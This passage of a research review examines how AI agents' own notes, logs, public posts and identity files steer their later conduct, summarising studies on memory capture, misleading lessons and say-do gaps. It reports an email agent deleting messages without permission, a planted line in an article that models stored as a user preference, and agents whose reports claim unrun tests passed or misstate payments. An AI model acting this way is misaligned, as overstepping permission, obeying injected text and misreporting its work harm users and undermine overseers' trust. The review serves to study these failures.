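A likely reason models continue a past course of action is that they learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another one. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that agents imitate their earlier responses as if they were worked examples. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' answers stayed as close to their previous responses in conversations that had gone badly as in those that had gone well.

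The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that could reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no influence. Showing other models only the most recent turns also helped. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

The harmful actions in History Anchors were easy to recognize as harmful, and the strongest models rejected them unless told to be consistent. In the addition task, a wrong total looks just like a right one. An agent may therefore be more likely to repeat errors that aren't obvious from its record, such as a slightly wrong description of its own habits.

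Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates come from reading descriptions of the failures, so they can't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

### Failing investments

People often put more money or effort into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, participants chose which division of a company should receive research money, learned how it had performed, then divided a further sum. They were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw had them write their names on every page of the materials to strengthen their sense of responsibility.

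People persist in games too. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which people filled nets with sea animals and kept pursuing one goal long after another had become better. Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched goals too often.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's experiment by having OpenAI's o4-mini split $20 million between two divisions. On average, the model gave a failing division $4.65 million if it had chosen that division earlier and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw found the opposite in people, who gave more when they had made the earlier choice themselves. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no effect of past spending on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in any of 12 conditions.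 However, *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned earlier spending.

Agents sometimes persist with an unproductive line of work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave nine models a question to answer by searching a small set of documents. They tested each model both after it saw a record of ten searches that followed a false lead and after it saw an equally long record of searches on unrelated documents. Eight of the nine models were less likely to find the productive line of search after the false lead. For seven of them, the difference was between 4 and 17 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, found the productive line in 87% of cases after the unrelated searches and 23.5% after the false lead.

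Xiao and Yu also presented the same failed searches either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no detectable difference in any model. People in Staw's experiment escalated because they had made the failing choice themselves, but these agents seem to have responded to the content of the record regardless of who produced it. The instructions may have contributed to this result, since they asked the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off.

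Barkett and colleagues did get o4-mini to favor a failing division by casting the model instead as an executive who had championed the division for more than 20 years and whose reputation and stock options depended on it. The character was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget.

An agent that has posted for months about its faith in a project might behave similarly if it reads those posts as a description of itself. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because it had no comparison group without the personal details, and the stock options alone gave the executive a reason to favor the division. The model may just have been playing the character it was given.

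## What happens when an agent rereads its own notes?

Besides recording what happened, an agent's notes usually include a conclusion, such as "use the other tool next time" or "the manager dislikes questions". In a later session, the agent may read the conclusion without the events behind it. If the conclusion is wrong, it can mislead the agent's next decision, and the agent may repeat the mistake when it writes another note after reading the first. Researchers have tested both single notes and long chains of them, but those notes concerned tools, users, permissions and facts, not the agent's own character.

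### A lesson from bad luck

A good decision can fail by chance, and an agent that writes a lesson after every failure may learn to avoid what works. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of how often each had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%.

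Each model read a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool because of its record and then hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first next time. The gap between the tools was so wide that the better tool was still the right choice after one more failure.

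Other sessions received a different note, either an irrelevant fact or a lesson from a run in which the same choice had succeeded. Across 11 models, readers picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases with the lesson from the failure, and in 0.4% with either of the other notes. All these readers knew about the failure, so knowing about it had little effect on its own. The lesson from the failure also had little effect on its own, since readers who saw the same lesson after a successful run picked the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

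The lessons came from instructions in ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's past runs into memory. It has separate instructions for successes and failures. For a failure, the writer is asked to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that. Nakayashiki suggests, but has not directly tested, that the failure instructions lead the writer to find fault where there was only bad luck.

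The study also tried two changes. One added three sentences telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, and to recommend something different only if it wasn't. The other gave the writer the same instruction after successes and failures, and let it conclude that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often readers picked the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

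| Model | Standard lesson (%) | Told to judge the decision (%) | Same instruction for both outcomes (%) | Irrelevant note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
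| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The three models missing from the table, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never picked the worse tool in these conditions. Opus 5.5 wrote in one of its lessons that "one failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Both changes to the instructions helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. A writer with permission to change nothing might also miss a genuine fault, but the study couldn't test this because none of its tools actually broke.

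Some of the misleading lessons were sensible advice that a later session misapplied. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max recommended trying the other backup tool right away if the first one failed during a run. The next session treated this as a reason to start with the other tool, although according to the log, failures were independent of one another. Such mistakes may come as much from how the later session read the advice as from how it was written. Nakayashiki didn't measure how often this happened.

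Some choices of the worse tool may not have been mistakes. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were one-off events, and about 18 points in the half where it didn't. Without that statement, a recent failure might suggest that the tool was currently faulty, though the lesson gave the reader no new information.

Kimi K3 never obeyed a planted note that simply ordered it to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 cases. But both followed the lessons their own model had written. An operator who tested them only with crude planted orders would miss this weakness.

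These lessons moved agents away from a choice an earlier run had made, so they didn't make agents more consistent with past conduct. But they did outweigh better evidence in the same context, which is one part of lock-in. The other part, persistence, remains untested because each reader saw one note and made one decision. Luck in the opposite direction had almost no effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, readers picked it in 0.4% of cases after reading the resulting lesson and 0.3% after reading an irrelevant note.

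An agent that publishes an account of every failure is in a similar position to the lesson writers. Readers expect such a post to name a cause, and "I was unlucky and would do the same again" is an unsatisfying explanation, so the agent may blame its method instead. If it later rereads the post, it might avoid a method that was working.

### From a passing remark to a lasting trait

Notes can also make a single remark look like a permanent trait. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, had five AI assistants help a user with an everyday job, such as organizing a garage. The user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Each assistant then wrote its own memory notes. Depending on the model, 78 to 100% of these notes recorded the remark, usually as a general fact. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, wrote that "the user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult".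 When the user didn't make the remark, at most 5% of the notes contained anything similar.

The assistants later answered questions on unrelated topics with the notes in their context. Cahyono checked whether the answers included the most important facts, such as the danger of carbon monoxide for someone setting up a generator near an attached garage. Four of the five models left out such facts more often with the notes than without them, by 5 to 14 percentage points, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Some of this increase came simply from having had an earlier chat. When the comparison was with notes from the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points. So the models readily turned a remark into a trait, but the evidence that the trait changed their later answers is weaker.

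A false note about what the user wanted had a much larger effect. In another condition, the user asked for a summary of a news article containing a planted line addressed to AI assistants. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always saved this line as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it. Afterward, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line.

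Cahyono tested two ways to keep models from omitting critical information when their notes described an anxious user who preferred short answers. The first told the models never to omit such information and to admit when they had shortened an answer. This mostly made them admit the gaps, and Gemini still left out something critical in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second had the models list what the user needed to know before considering the user's profile, which restored more of the missing content in four of the five models.

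All these notes described the user. A note about the agent itself could grow in the same way, from "I asked before clearing the folder on Monday" to "I am a cautious agent", but the study didn't test this. If such notes do grow, the second remedy could be adapted by having the agent work out what a task requires before loading the identity file.

### Log entries read as permission

An agent that forgets or misremembers what it is allowed to do can cause harm while believing it is following the rules. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, mention an email agent that deleted more than 200 messages in February 2026, though its owner had only asked it to review them. The owner had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it lost that instruction when its context was compressed.

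In their own experiments, one model, the writer, read messages from a fictional organization and recorded who could buy, change or trade what. A second model, the executor, received requests and saw only those records. When the writer worked from the full history at once, the executor carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests on average. When the writer instead updated its previous records after each batch of messages, without seeing the older messages again, the executor carried out 27.7%.

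The records caused these failures. When they wrongly showed that an action was allowed, the executor took it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the records and changed nothing else, the executor took the action in 1 of 390 trials.

Cerruti and colleagues then fed a record of the agent's conduct back into its memory. After each request, they added a log line describing what the executor had done, and the writer updated its records. They went through the requests three times. In a control version, the writer made the same number of updates from notices with no content.

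The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control version. In one case, the executor had correctly refused to place a $5,700 order for coffee service and passed it to a person. The writer read the log entry and recorded an active permission for the same buyer, vendor, category and amount.

These false permissions affected behavior less than one might expect. Rereading a record of its own conduct reduced the agent's usefulness more than its safety. By the third pass, the executor took unauthorized actions 2.7 percentage points more often than in the control version, and carried out authorized requests 14.3 points less often, up from 3.8 points after the first pass. The cybersecurity records retained fewer genuine permissions than in the control version, though the researchers couldn't identify which log lines had displaced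 them. In finance, the agent's log made no difference to either rate.

Writers told to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted made 91% fewer records based on the agent's own log, but this instruction didn't restore the lost legitimate actions. The table compares it with three other remedies, which the researchers tested without the log lines. The first two rows give the three fields equal weight, while the last two weight them by number of requests.

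| Remedy | Unauthorized requests carried out (%) | Authorized requests carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the writer whose approval counts | 27.7 → 13.5 | 94.5 → 92.2 |
| Rebuild the records from the full history every three batches | 27.7 → 4.3 | 94.5 → 96.0 |
| Delete records that cite anyone without authority | 23.5 → 7.3 | 93.1 → 53.2 |
| Have the writer list changes and let ordinary code apply them | 23.4 → 9.3 | 93.0 → 68.6 |

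Rebuilding worked best, though the writer had to read up to three times as much text. But its benefit can disappear quickly. In a small purchasing test, the executor carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The instruction backfired in cybersecurity, where unauthorized actions rose from 10.5% to 20.4%. Writers there produced more malformed updates, which the program rejected, so old permissions stayed in force.

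The firm's agent could make the same mistake with a post. "I cleared out three old project folders this week" describes what it did, perhaps on the manager's orders. If the agent updates its notes from its blog, the sentence could become "I'm allowed to clear out old project folders". The agent would need to rebuild its notes from the original messages, rather than from earlier posts, to see who had approved what.

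### When each answer becomes the next record

Each mistake described so far started with one note or a few log lines. An agent that answers from its notes and saves every answer could repeat a mistake indefinitely. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the simplest version of this loop and ran it for 150 steps.

The agent's memory store started with ten records about an invented company, each giving a value for the same figure. Because the company was invented, the model couldn't know the figure from its training. Some records gave the true value, and the rest gave a value with one digit changed. At every step, the program gave the model eight records picked at random, asked for the figure, and added the answer to the store as a new record. The store was append-only, meaning the program never removed records. The question included no warning that some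 records might be wrong.

Chen and colleagues describe the loop using the number of records in the store, *n*, and the fraction of them that are false, called the false share *f*. At each step the model reads *k* records, here eight, of which a fraction φ is false. The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the model then gives a false answer. It would jump from 0 to 1 at φ = 1/2 for a model that always followed the majority, and would be flat for one that ignored its notes.

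Because the program picks records at random, φ varies from step to step even when *f* stays the same. Averaging the copy function over all the possible selections gives the overall chance of a false answer:

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}[\gamma(\varphi)]$$

The false share then changes, on average, by this much per step:

$$\dot{f} = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$$

The share of false records tends to rise if the chance that the next record is false is higher than the current share, and to fall if it is lower. Dividing by *n* reflects that one more record changes a large store less than a small one. For a single step the exact divisor is *n* + 1, but the difference soon becomes negligible.

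Suppose nine of the ten starting records are false. A random selection of eight includes the only true record 80% of the time, so the model sees seven false records out of eight. The other 20% of the time, all eight are false. Suppose also that the model gives a false answer 70% of the time in the first case and always in the second. These two probabilities are invented for the example. The overall chance of a false answer is then:

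$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.76$$

This is below the current false share of 0.9, so the share should fall slightly on average:

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.9}{11} \approx -0.013$$

But no single run follows the average. The next record is either false, which raises the share of false records to 10 out of 11, or 91%, or true, which lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82%. Each answer makes another of the same kind more likely because it changes the evidence the model sees at the next step. After a false answer, the store still has only one true record, and a selection of eight misses it 27% of the time. After a true answer, the store has two true records, and a selection of eight misses both 5% of the time.

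Two runs of Gemma 3 27B started with similar evidence but ended very differently. Both began with nine false records out of ten, and in both the model first read seven false records and one true one. It then answered correctly in one run and gave the false value in the other. Over 150 steps, the model gave the true answer 148 times in the first run, which ended with 7% of its records false, and never in the second, which ended with 99% false. The invented company and its figure differed between the runs.

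### Why runs end near an extreme

A memory store is captured when false records dominate it and the model keeps copying them into new ones. Chen and colleagues counted a run as captured if more than half of its records were false at the end. They ran five open-weight models 44 times each, starting each run with nine false records out of ten. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended in capture, with an average false share of about 95%. Another 39 ended with a false share of 31% or less, and the remaining eight ended between 31% and 50%. The average across all runs was 79%, but fewer than one run in ten ended within 10 points of it.

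The gap in the middle depends on how the model reads its notes. Real models were more likely to give a false answer when they read more false records, so small early differences grew. When the model was replaced with a random process that gave a false answer 30% of the time regardless of the records, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. A captured store always keeps its original true record, so after 150 false answers it holds 159 false records out of 160, or 99.4%. Several runs reached that limit.

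A store doesn't have to begin mostly false. Gemma 3 27B ended in capture in 10 of 20 runs that started with a single false record out of ten. When false records are rare, a selection of *k* records contains one with a probability of about *kf*. The chance of a false answer is therefore about *kf* multiplied by γ(1/*k*), the probability that the model copies a lone false record. False records tend to spread if this product is greater than *f*, which gives the threshold:

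$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}$$

With eight records (*k* = 8), the threshold of 1/*k* is 12.5%. A model that repeats a lone false record more than one time in eight will tend to increase the share of false records. In a separate test with 36 real facts about capital cities, the 1/*k* threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

The equation is less helpful when most records are already false. For four of the five models, it predicts that the average false share will fall from 90%, yet most runs of each model ended in capture. The equation tracks only the average, so it misses the early luck that decides a run. Chen and colleagues got better predictions by simulating individual answers from each model's measured copy function. For company figures they hadn't used to measure that function, the simulated capture rates were off by 7 to 8 percentage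 points on average.

### Early corrections

In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction the false share had moved after two steps predicted whether the run would end in capture. Waiting until step 30 didn't improve the prediction. Chen and colleagues say they can't explain this. Early records carry more weight in a small store, but the team calculated that a run could still have reached either extreme from any position during the first 49 steps.

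They also tested when corrections help most by adding a fixed number of true records early, evenly throughout the run, or at the end. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in capture. Without corrections, it was 47%.

| True records added | Early | Evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Five early corrections did more good than 45 late ones. Part of the reason is that adding a true record lowers the share of false ones more when the store is small. If 90% of records are false, one true record lowers that share to 82% in a store of 10, but only to 89.4% in a store of 150. An early correction also has longer to influence later answers.

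Each figure in the table comes from 15 runs, so the percentages are rough. In a larger sample of 220 runs without corrections, 79% ended in capture, compared with 47% in the table. Early corrections also worked better than late ones in a larger test with 220 runs for each schedule.

Chen and colleagues added a gate that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority. When most records in the store were true at the start, the gate helped or did no harm. When most were false, the gate rejected correct answers because they disagreed with the majority, and every model ended with about 99.3% false records, including models that had sometimes recovered without the gate. Labeling where each record came from helped only if the label was related to whether the record was true.

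An operator might well ask an agent to publish only posts that are consistent with its earlier ones. This rule would keep out later mistakes if the early posts were accurate, but would block corrections if those posts were wrong.

### How far these results carry over

Capture depends heavily on how the program selects records. When Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with a search that ranked records by similarity to the question, capture fell from 53% of runs to 3% for stores that began with one false record out of ten. For stores that began with nine false records, it rose from roughly 90% to 100%. The search returned the same eight records at every step, so the model kept receiving ones from whichever side, true or false, had the majority at the start. Most real agents use ranked search, so the percentages from random selection don't apply to them directly.

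Models also copied less when they had knowledge of their own. When all eight records gave a false figure for the invented company, the models always repeated it. For real capital cities, they repeated a false answer 71% of the time when they knew little about the country or region and 41% when they knew it well. But capture also occurred in larger models. All 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, ended in capture.

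Statements about an agent's character are probably more like statements about the invented company than statements about a famous capital. A model's training data doesn't cover whether this particular agent asked before deleting files last week. The model may have general habits that its old posts can't easily override, but the experiment included nothing comparable. The experiment's records also had one correct answer, whereas "I am a patient agent" may be partly true, true on some days or too vague to check, so it would be hard to say what share of a blog full of such statements was false.

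### Is a public archive an append-only store?

A blog grows like Chen and colleagues' store, with new posts normally added to the old ones rather than replacing them. If an agent's first ten posts contain a mistaken account of how it works, a later correction dilutes the mistake but doesn't remove it. Accurate early posts remain too. If an agent rereads its earlier writing before it writes more, as Envoy9 does, one post can shape the next.

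Unlike the records in the experiment, a post can disappear, as Envoy9's withdrawn essay did, or be edited. Copies on other sites may survive, so an agent that searches the web could still find the old version. An identity file is even less like an append-only store, because a new version usually overwrites the last one.

The loop also breaks when an agent writes without its archive, as Claude Opus 3 does if staff don't supply its earlier essays. Agents that read their archives rarely pick posts at random. An agent that loads its five newest posts will stop seeing an early mistake unless a newer post repeats it. An agent that loads the same pinned self-description every time is more like the ranked search, which kept returning the same records and favored whichever side started ahead.

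Publication lets readers object, as Foma's did, which adds a source of correction that the closed loop lacked. Based on the timing results, an objection to an agent's first few posts should have more effect than the same objection a year later, provided that the agent reads it in later sessions.

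## Do agents act as their published self-descriptions say?

If an agent's posts misdescribe what it does, following them would change its conduct rather than preserve it. The say-do gap is the difference between what an agent says it does or will do and what it actually does. Moltbook, the network where Envoy9 has a profile, launched in January 2026. Its agents describe themselves in profiles and post in public, which provides plenty of material for studying this gap.

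### Profiles and posts on Moltbook

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and about 108,000 profiles collected from Moltbook over 40 days. The profiles were similar. About 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 18% called themselves helpers or assistants.

The researchers compared each agent's profile with its posts by dividing the number of distinct words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 2.3%. They also found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile, and concluded that profiles rarely predict behavior.

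Neither figure is strong evidence about conduct. Word overlap is bound to be low when one text is far shorter than the other. Suppose a profile contains ten different words and the agent's posts contain 400 different words, including all ten. The overlap is 10 divided by 400, or 2.5%, so an agent that used every word of its profile could score about the same as the average agent on Moltbook. A profile that says "helpful assistant" also describes a manner rather than a topic, and an agent can be helpful in a community on any topic.

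Agents' choice of community partly reflected a default. Every code example in Moltbook's instructions to agents used the "general" community, which received 63% of all posts. About 64% of the posts there were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens. Most other communities mixed nearly all topics, so an agent with a profile about philosophy could easily have written about it outside a philosophy community.

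The platform's instructions affected agents' behavior more clearly than their profiles did. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. When the platform limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Profiles may have had little effect for a similar reason. A profile can't guide an agent's posts if the agent's program shows it to others but doesn't load it before the agent posts.

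Replies probably did little to correct inaccurate self-descriptions either, because about 91% of authors never commented in a thread they had started. Some may still have read the replies without answering.

### Changing the identity file

An agent receives its identity file before it acts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program whose identity file is named SOUL.md. Four agents differed from a control agent only in this file, and all five used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

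"Oracle" had instructions in its file to speak rarely but with certainty. "Explainer" was cooperative and talkative, "Contrarian" liked to argue, and "Mirror" was agreeable and reserved. The table shows how they wrote. The fourth column counts words and phrases such as "but", "however" and "I disagree", which the researchers used as a rough sign of disagreement.

| Agent | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Contrasting phrases per 100 sentences | Communities used |
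|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Mirror | 84 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Control | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| Explainer | 261 | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The agents wrote much as their files described, and the differences in length are too large to dismiss. But only one agent used each file, so the experiment can't show how much two agents with the same file would have differed. The prompt that started each session also told the agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", so, as in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment with harmful histories, they had both a description and an instruction to match it.

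The measures also mostly cover style. An agent can use "however" often and still give in as soon as someone objects. Checking a file's claim that an agent is honest would require a different test, such as whether the agent admits a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

The underlying model also had an influence, alongside the identity file. In a related comparison, agents with default files averaged 216 words on Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 on GPT-5.4, so an agent with the same description may act differently after a change of model.

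Together, the two studies suggest that a self-description influences an agent's behavior more by being in its identity file than by being public. Neither tested this directly, because neither moved the same text from a profile into an identity file and measured what changed.

### When agents rewrite their stated values

Wilson and colleagues didn't let their agents edit SOUL.md, but agents in the MicroVerse simulation can revise their self-descriptions (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, *MICROVERSE*, August 2026). The simulation placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they had to find water to survive. Each character had a permanent original profile and an editable current profile, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.

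A character could revise its profile only when it had stored enough memories that it rated as important. The program then showed the model both profiles and some of those memories, and prompted it to judge whether the character had changed. Between revisions, characters could move, search for supplies, trade, talk or attack. The program never enforced their moral boundaries, so a character could act against what it had written.

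Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompt was to compare an old self-description with a newer one, which encourages a story about personal change, so this line may not reflect self-knowledge gained from experience.

The longest example is Hale, a water trader who buys cheaply in the wet season and charges desperate people in the dry one. Hale died before its first revision in six of the nine runs. In another run, it revised its identity five times without completing a trade. It wrote that it had failed its boundaries "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice". It called appearing to search without searching effectively "search-theater", and its final personality description included "capable of self-deception".

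Hale's revisions described a gap between what it said and what it did, but writing about the gap did not lead to a trade. This doesn't prove that Hale ignored its new principles, because a trade needs a willing partner and the boundary that Ng and colleagues quote required Hale to acknowledge its failures, not to sell anything. Ng and colleagues warn that a revised profile doesn't by itself show that a character's actions have changed. To find out, researchers would have to compare what characters did before and after each revision.

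Counting revisions can be misleading too. In one run, the seven characters with ruthless profiles had a net gain of nine boundaries, but a net gain of only one that protected other people. The program's settings also affected how often characters revised their profiles. In a separate set of short runs, five of the 25 characters did so when the program prompted them to reflect after relatively few important memories, compared with one when it waited much longer. An operator who schedules frequent self-reviews may likewise get frequent announcements of change even if the agent's conduct stays the same.

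### Plans, reports and the action log

The program a coding agent runs in logs every file the agent opens and every command it runs, which creates a record the agent doesn't write itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared these logs with what agents wrote before and after their work, using 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects.

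On average, an agent's final report referred to 9.4% of its actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But it was also hard to tell from the reports what was missing. A model that estimated from a report how many actions of each type the agent had taken scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

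The agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the reports then followed the plan or the actual work. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then found the longest sequence of actions, known as the LCS, that two records shared in the same order, ignoring any other actions in between. For a report *R*, plan *P* and log *L*, their "repair" index is:

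$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here |*R*| is the number of actions in the report. The index is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It only reads and edits the file, but reports having done all three. The report shares three actions with the plan and two with the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

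The typical index was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favor the plan. However, the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as reports drifting back toward the plan when the work has departed from it.

Part of this pattern follows from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only if the agent has departed from its plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains any sequence that the report shares with the plan. Some rise would therefore appear even if agents had no tendency to describe an abandoned plan as completed.

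Individual examples are easier to interpret. One report said "All tests pass", but the log contained no test run. Another said that the agent had sent its changes to a shared repository, although it had only checked their status.

The researchers couldn't determine how common such false claims are. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found 67% of these claims supported, and the human coder found 36% supported. Because the two agreed on only 56% of the claims, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on the full set. The 36% isn't an estimate for all reports either, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover different kinds of verdict.

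Agents can give false accounts of their actions even when they have records to check. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The emails contained 137 false claims about payments, all of which the agents could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of cases, they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents were confused or misrepresenting what they had done.

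These errors matter more when an agent later relies on its own account. Suppose the firm's agent plans to ask before deleting each folder, asks about only two of five, and then posts that it asked before deleting anything. A later session that reads the post but not the log may wrongly infer that the agent usually asks first. Following the post would make the agent more careful than it had been. But if the post had falsely said that the agent had permission, relying on it could make the agent less careful.

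### Does a self-prediction describe the model making it?

Reports can be wrong because an agent leaves out or misstates what it did. Predictions can also be wrong because a model may have no particular knowledge of how it tends to behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tested this using nine sets of behavioral tests, which covered behaviors such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules.

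The researchers measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and, in a parallel version, those of "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

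| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models given only a description of the situation could barely predict when they would behave in a given way. Their predictions improved when they saw the test questions, but predictions about AI agents in general were at least as accurate. On average, a model's answers correlated about as strongly with its own behavior (0.27) as with that of other models (0.25).

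The models differed from one another, so each had distinctive behavior it could have known about. On tests of whether agents followed a company's policies, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. Leading models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Working from a description, they predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was about 9 points.

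Models' predictions improved when they could see a record of their own measured rates under other conditions, with the correlation rising to 0.19. But a separate model that saw the same record reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record and not in any private access a model has to its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system that can search a record of its own behavior might describe itself accurately without introspection.

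Training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions about the behavior in that record, but it also changed that behavior. As a result, the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

The experiments tested models, not persistent agents with months of notes. An agent with a good log could have far more information about its habits than the underlying model has. But an agent that writes "I don't give in to pressure" without checking such a log is probably relying on a favorable general idea of how AI assistants behave.

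### What rereading a generic description would do

A generic self-description could still influence the agent that rereads it. Most of the evidence suggests that text in a model's context can change its next answer whether or not the text is accurate. But if "I'm a careful, honest assistant" comes from a shared idea of AI assistants, rereading it should strengthen that shared character more than any trait particular to the agent. The Moltbook profiles suggest that many agents could write nearly the same sentence, in which case they would all be keeping to the same description.

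This would be a limited consistency pressure. The agent's early posts would make it behave more like an assistant in general, but they wouldn't preserve a personality it had developed through its own experience. Two agents running on the same model might even exchange archives without acting much differently. An experimenter could test this by giving each agent its own posts in some sessions and the other agent's in the rest, with the names changed to match.

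The effect of the flattering slant is harder to predict. An agent that overstates its resistance to pressure might become more resistant after rereading the claim. It might also see no reason to guard against a weakness it has publicly claimed not to have. None of these studies tested what happens when an agent rereads such a claim.

Self-descriptions can be distinctive. Oracle's file led it to write posts unlike those of any other agent in the experiment, but the researchers had written that file to be distinctive. Posts should reveal more about an individual agent when they report particular events. A later session could learn something from "On Tuesday I deleted a folder without asking, and the manager had to restore it" that it couldn't learn from a statement about being careful.

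### Promises and apologies

Some posts also commit the agent to future conduct. To keep a promise such as "I'll ask first next time", the agent needs a way to carry it into the next session. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make promises that their programs give them no way to keep. They gave the models 293 requests, such as setting a reminder for tomorrow or remembering a food allergy.

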